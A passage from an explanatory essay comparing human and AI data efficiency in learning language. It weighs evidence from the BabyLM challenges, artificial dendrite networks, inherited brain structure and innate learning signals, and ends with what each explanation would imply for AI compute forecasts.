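So a network of ordinary artificial units can get close to an adult's score with about as many words as a child hears. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that some small models did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Most of the extra text that developers use evidently goes into learning things other than basic grammar.

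The small models do much worse on rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, an English speaker moves the second "is" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Moving the first one instead would produce "Is the boy who smiling is happy?" Children rarely hear sentences that distinguish the two rules, yet they learn the right one. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on up to 100 million words scored barely above chance on forming questions, and that more text within that range didn't help. Small models also do worse than people on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

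The BLiMP scores make the models look more data-efficient than they are in some respects. Most of the models that Bazin and colleagues reviewed went through their text between 3 and 10 times, whereas a child hears each sentence once. GPT-BERT trains partly by filling in hidden words from the words on both sides, which a listener can't do. A third of its training text came from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model wrote, so GPT-BERT may have benefited indirectly from that model's training data.

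Results from models trained repeatedly on the same text suggest that compute can partly replace data. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between training FLOP and performance when entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked. After the organisers limited most entrants to the equivalent of ten passes, Charpentier and colleagues found a positive correlation only in the part of the competition where models learned from a teacher model.

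### What the word count leaves out

A child also learns from seeing, touching and moving. In 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, estimated that the optic nerves carry about 20 million bytes per second. At that rate, a four-year-old who has been awake for about 16,000 hours has taken in roughly 10^15 bytes, about 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model at the time.

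Much of that data is repetitive, and sight can't be essential for learning grammar, since blind children learn to speak fluently. BabyLM has also tested whether pictures help. In 2024 no entry in its image and text track beat the organisers' own models. The only competitor in 2025 scored 27 on the vision tests, compared with 49 and 50 for the organisers' two models. These results may reflect poor methods more than a lack of useful information in pictures. Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that the processed image data they supplied may have limited performance.

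AI systems can also learn quickly after training. A language model can pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt without changing its parameters. Google reported in 2024 that its Gemini 1.5 model learned to translate English into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, from a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences. It did about as well as a person who learned from the same materials.

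But a model has to be trained before it can learn from a prompt. Charpentier and colleagues cite a study in which the internal circuits needed for this appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A child learns quickly after far less experience. The comparison depends on whether evolution counts as the early part of a child's training.

### How dendrites could help a learner

To learn from a mistake, a network has to work out which of its connections contributed to it. Artificial networks do this with backpropagation, which traces the error backwards through the layers. Neurons have no obvious way to do the same. *Leveraging dendritic properties to advance machine learning and neuro-inspired computing* (Pagkalos, Makarov and Poirazi, 2023) describes dendrites as a source of possible solutions. If feedback from later brain areas arrives on one part of a neuron and ordinary input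 on another, the neuron could compare them and adjust its own synapses.

*Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* (2025) uses this idea to train a network to recognise handwritten digits. Its two hidden layers each contain 500 excitatory units and separate groups of inhibitory units that act on the soma or the dendrites. Each layer receives a signal from above about what its activity should have been, and calculates its error locally. This may explain how brains learn without backpropagation, but not why they would need less data, because computers can already calculate the effect of every weight exactly.

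Dendrites may also let an animal learn from a single event. Certain cells in the hippocampus fire when an animal is at a particular place. In 2017 Katie Bittner, Jeffrey Magee and colleagues triggered long calcium spikes in the dendrites of hippocampal cells while mice ran on a treadmill. On later laps, the cell began to fire near the place where the mouse had been during the spike, sometimes after only one spike. The spike had strengthened synapses that were active up to several seconds before or after it.

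This is strong evidence that dendrites help animals learn quickly. But a computer can also store a single event by writing it to memory. AI systems have more trouble working out what one event implies about new situations, which the mouse experiment didn't test.

Dendrites may also protect against forgetting. When an ordinary network learns several tasks, changes that improve one can spoil another. *Avoiding Catastrophe* (2022) gives each unit several artificial dendrites that respond to a signal about the current task. The dendrite that best matches the signal strengthens or weakens the unit's response, so different tasks use largely different sets of units. In a test of learning several tasks at once, this network did far better than an ordinary three-layer network with 500,000 more parameters. A learner that overwrites less should need fewer repetitions, but the test measured performance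 for a given network size, not how much data the dendrites save.

### Networks with artificial dendrites

*Dendrites endow artificial neural networks with accurate, robust and parameter-efficient learning* (Chavlis and Poirazi, 2025) shows the clearest parameter savings. It describes image classifiers in which each soma received input only from its own dendrites, and each dendrite received 16 pixels. Each dendrite therefore needs only 16 weights, compared with 784 for a standard unit that takes in a whole image of 28 by 28 pixels.

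Across several standard image sets, the dendritic networks matched the best ordinary network while using 10 to 1,000 times fewer parameters. Their best accuracy was slightly higher, and they coped better with noisy images. They were also less prone to overfitting, in which a network learns accidental details of its training examples and does worse on new ones.

Most of this benefit seems to come from how the dendrites were connected, because each one was a standard artificial unit. When Chavlis and Poirazi let every dendrite receive the whole image, the dendritic network lost its advantage in parameters. Networks with equally few connections, arranged at random, came closer to the dendritic ones but were still less efficient. The dendritic networks also didn't save compute, because keeping the missing connections at zero took an extra multiplication step during training, which increased FLOP.

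Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026), in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, asked whether a network with a fixed number of parameters should have many simple neurons or fewer complex ones. They used the ELM neuron, the compact model that can imitate a simulated cortical cell, and made it more or less complex by changing its number of memory units. If each neuron has k_e parameters for its internal processing and k_c for its connections, then a budget of P parameters pays for:

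number of neurons = P / (k_e + k_c)

The researchers trained the networks to add two spoken digits and to predict the next character in 100 million bytes of Wikipedia text. On both tasks, networks with moderately complex neurons did better than networks with very simple or very complex ones. On the text task, when the researchers quadrupled the parameter budget, the best design went from 512 neurons with 15 memory units each to 1,024 neurons with 25 each, so the larger budget favoured both more neurons and more complex ones. An intermediate design was still best when they measured the budget in FLOP or running time instead of parameters.

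They explain this with a formula for how much useful information a layer of N neurons carries:

information = ½ × sum of log2(1 + s × i^(−β)) for neurons i = 1 to N

Here s is the strength of each neuron's useful signal compared with its error. It rises as the neuron becomes more complex, up to a limit. The factor i^(−β) reduces the contribution of each additional neuron, since each one partly repeats what the others already represent. Complex neurons have a higher s, but the budget allows fewer of them, so the best design uses neurons of intermediate complexity.

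This is better evidence for complex units than the imitation studies, because it measures performance on tasks. It also weakens the assumption that simple units are always the best choice for AI. But the study used small networks and only one type of neuron. The researchers' early experiments with transformers, the design behind most language models, found a similar trade-off between the number and size of the modules that handle attention. Existing AI systems may therefore already get some of the benefit of complex units by combining simple units into complex modules.

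Safaai, Richards and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of dendrite shape in *Trainable sparse dendritic networks reveal regime-dependent roles for shunting inhibition and morphology*. They trained populations of 64 neurons to classify small photographs, giving each neuron 120 dendritic compartments in one of four arrangements. These ranged from one in which all 120 compartments connected directly to the soma to one in which signals passed through up to four levels of branches. All four had the same number of connections and parameters.

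Deeper trees slightly reduced accuracy on clean images. They helped with noisy images when inhibition worked by division, as it can in real dendrites, but not when it worked by subtraction. Safaai and colleagues contrast this with the finding by Aizenbud and colleagues that the shape of human dendrites makes cells harder to imitate, and conclude that a more complex response doesn't automatically help with a task that a network has to learn.

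The researchers also replaced two large layers of the image classifier AlexNet with a dendritic network. This network kept about 1.4 million parameters after training, compared with about 54 million in the original layers, and was 1.3 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary sparse network of about the same size. Training had to store many more possible connections than the final network kept. The original AlexNet was still more accurate, and ordinary layers that they trained and then pruned performed about as well as the dendritic ones.

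These three studies measure how well a network performs with a given number of parameters. To test whether dendrites reduce the need for data, researchers would have to train dendritic and ordinary networks on, for example, all, a tenth and a hundredth of the examples, and see whether the dendritic ones lose less accuracy. Spieler and colleagues suggest varying the amount of data in future work. A network with fewer parameters might need less data, because it has less room to memorise chance patterns, and the reduced overfitting that Chavlis and Poirazi observed is weak evidence for this. But ordinary methods of preventing overfitting also reduce the need for data.

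The artificial dendrites are also much simpler than real ones, so they may lack whatever makes biological learning efficient. *Going deeper with morphologically detailed neural networks by simulation-based gradient propagation* (2026) reports that little research has been done on training deep networks of detailed neurons, because simulating realistic dendrites takes so much computation.

### Inherited structure

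Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn from animal brains* (2019) that animals learn quickly because they are born with much of what they need. For example, a spider can hunt from birth and a foal can walk within hours.

Like Kurzweil, Zador points out that the genome is too small to list every connection in the brain. Using 37 bits to identify the target of each of 10^14 connections would take 3.7×10^15 bits, but the human genome holds about 6×10^9. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck. Because of it, evolution has to pass on short rules for building circuits, and he suggests that these rules give the brain a structure that makes later learning easy.

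In artificial networks, built-in structure can reduce the amount of data needed for training. Convolutional networks are designed on the assumption that nearby pixels belong together and that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. In 2020, Google researchers found that transformers, which have fewer such assumptions built in, did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images but better when trained on up to 300 million. *The Giant Hippocampus* (Seol, 2026) cites the efficiency of convolutional networks as a reason to give AI systems specialised parts like the brain's, but does not build such a system to test the idea.

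Inherited structure explains how a foal walks better than it explains how a student learns algebra. Sutskever raises this objection in the same interview. He says evolution had a long time to prepare people for seeing and moving, but people also learn mathematics and programming efficiently, and these skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them. Language is a disputed case. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children must be born with rules that limit which grammars they consider. Some researchers think language models have refuted him, but Bazin and colleagues point out that models still need far more text than a child to do consistently well, though they stress that this doesn't prove Chomsky right.

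Inherited structure and complex neurons partly overlap as explanations, since the genome also determines the types of dendrites and ion channels. But convolutional networks need less data because of how their simple units connect, so built-in structure can reduce the data needed without complicated units.

### Innate goals and chosen experiences

Steven Byrnes and the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone emphasise signals that guide what the brain learns. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), Byrnes divides the brain into a large part that learns and a smaller "steering" part, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, which supplies innate rewards and reactions. Marblestone, Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording argued in *Toward an integration of deep learning and neuroscience* (2016) that the brain trains itself with many objectives, which vary between regions and change as a child develops.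 A language model, by contrast, spends most of its training on one objective, predicting the next token.

A simple innate signal can make a hard problem much easier. In 2012 Shimon Ullman and colleagues wrote a program to find hands in unlabelled videos. They gave it one built-in bias, which was to detect when a moving thing makes another thing move. Hands do this often, so the program soon collected good examples of hands and learned to recognise them even when they were still.

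An experiment with rats is harder to explain by neuron complexity. In 1966 John Garcia and Robert Koelling gave rats flavoured water while lights flashed and a clicker sounded. Rats that then felt sick later avoided the flavour but not the lights and noise. Rats that received an electric shock did the opposite. Both groups had the same kinds of neurons and the same experience of the water, but they learned different things because their brains were predisposed to connect sickness with flavour and shock with lights and noise.

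Animals also influence what they experience. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in pairs. One kitten walked around a drum while the other rode in a basket that copied the first kitten's movements. Both saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten learned to guide its movements normally by sight. The psychologist Alison Gopnik compares young children to scientists, who learn by trying things and seeing what happens.

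BabyLM results give this explanation mixed support. Arranging the text from simple to complex, as if for a growing child, hasn't consistently improved results. Choosing what to train a model on according to its progress has worked better. In 2025 some entrants trained models with feedback from a larger model, but these generally scored lower than models trained on text alone. None of these models could explore a room or ask an adult what something was called, so the experiments tested only a small part of the idea.

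### More connections or better algorithms

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to develop backpropagation, thinks this AI learning method may be better than the brain's at storing a lot of knowledge in few connections. He told MIT Technology Review in 2023 that large language models had at most a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a brain, yet GPT-4 knew hundreds of times more than any one person.

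On this view, brains and language models have solved different problems. A person has at least 10^14 synapses but lives for only a few billion seconds, so the brain has many connections and little experience to train them with. Llama 3.1-405B had the opposite problem, with about 37 training tokens for every parameter. A learning method that is efficient in one of these situations may be inefficient in the other.

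Brains may learn from less data partly because they are large. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that larger language models need fewer examples to reach the same accuracy. If the trend continues far enough, a model with 100 trillion parameters would learn more from each word than current models do, even if its units were simple. Nobody knows whether it would learn as much from each word as a child does.

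Hinton also questioned whether people learn new things faster than AI. He told the magazine that because adults bring years of experience to a new task, it is fair to compare them with a model that has already finished its main training, and that such models learn new tasks very fast.

The remaining possibility is that people use a better algorithm that AI researchers haven't found. Sutskever favours this explanation, and Byrnes expects the cortex to have a learning algorithm of its own. Past improvements in algorithms make it plausible. In 2021 Weirui Ye and colleagues presented EfficientZero, a program that exceeded average human scores on a standard set of Atari games after about two hours of play on each. It used ordinary artificial units and roughly matched an earlier DeepMind program with 500 times less data. Within BabyLM's 100-million-word limit, GPT-BERT's training method and design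 helped it score 86% on BLiMP, compared with 75% for a standard GPT-2.

The neuron that took a seven-layer network to imitate came from a rat, and rats can't learn grammar no matter how many sentences they hear. Human neurons are somewhat harder to imitate than rat neurons, but the human brain also has hundreds of times more neurons and a different inherited structure. Comparing the two species therefore also can't show which difference explains why only humans learn grammar.

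### What a dendritic explanation would mean for forecasts

Even if dendrites turned out to explain the gap, the effect on forecasts would depend on how they save data.

Complex neurons might help people learn from less data through a learning rule that researchers don't yet know. AI would then lack an algorithm, and a higher brain compute estimate wouldn't help predict when someone will find it. Once found, the rule might run on ordinary chips with little compute. Neuroscientists might discover it by studying dendrites, or AI researchers might find an equivalent without studying them, as they found backpropagation without knowing how neurons solve the same problem.

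Alternatively, dendrites might let people learn from less data by doing more computation on each experience. A child who hears 5 million words a year hears one about every six seconds on average, counting sleep. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain performs about 6×10^15 FLOP in that time. Training Llama 3.1-405B took about 3×10^12 FLOP per token, roughly 2,000 times less. Most of the brain's activity has nothing to do with the latest word, but even on this low estimate, the brain could be doing much more computation on each word than Llama's training did on each token.

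In that case AI would need more compute for each example, but also fewer examples:

training compute = FLOP per example × number of examples

Even a large increase in computation per neuron could reduce total training compute if it saved enough data. If more complex units took 1,000 times as much compute per word but reduced the words needed from 10^13 to 10^8, training compute would fall by a factor of 100. If they took a million times as much, it would rise by a factor of ten.

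The gap may also matter little for most of what developers want. They have made up for it by training models on enormous amounts of text, and they can copy a model after training it once, while every person has to learn separately. The gap would matter more in work where examples are scarce or slow to collect, and a forecast of AI that matches people at everything has to cover that work too.
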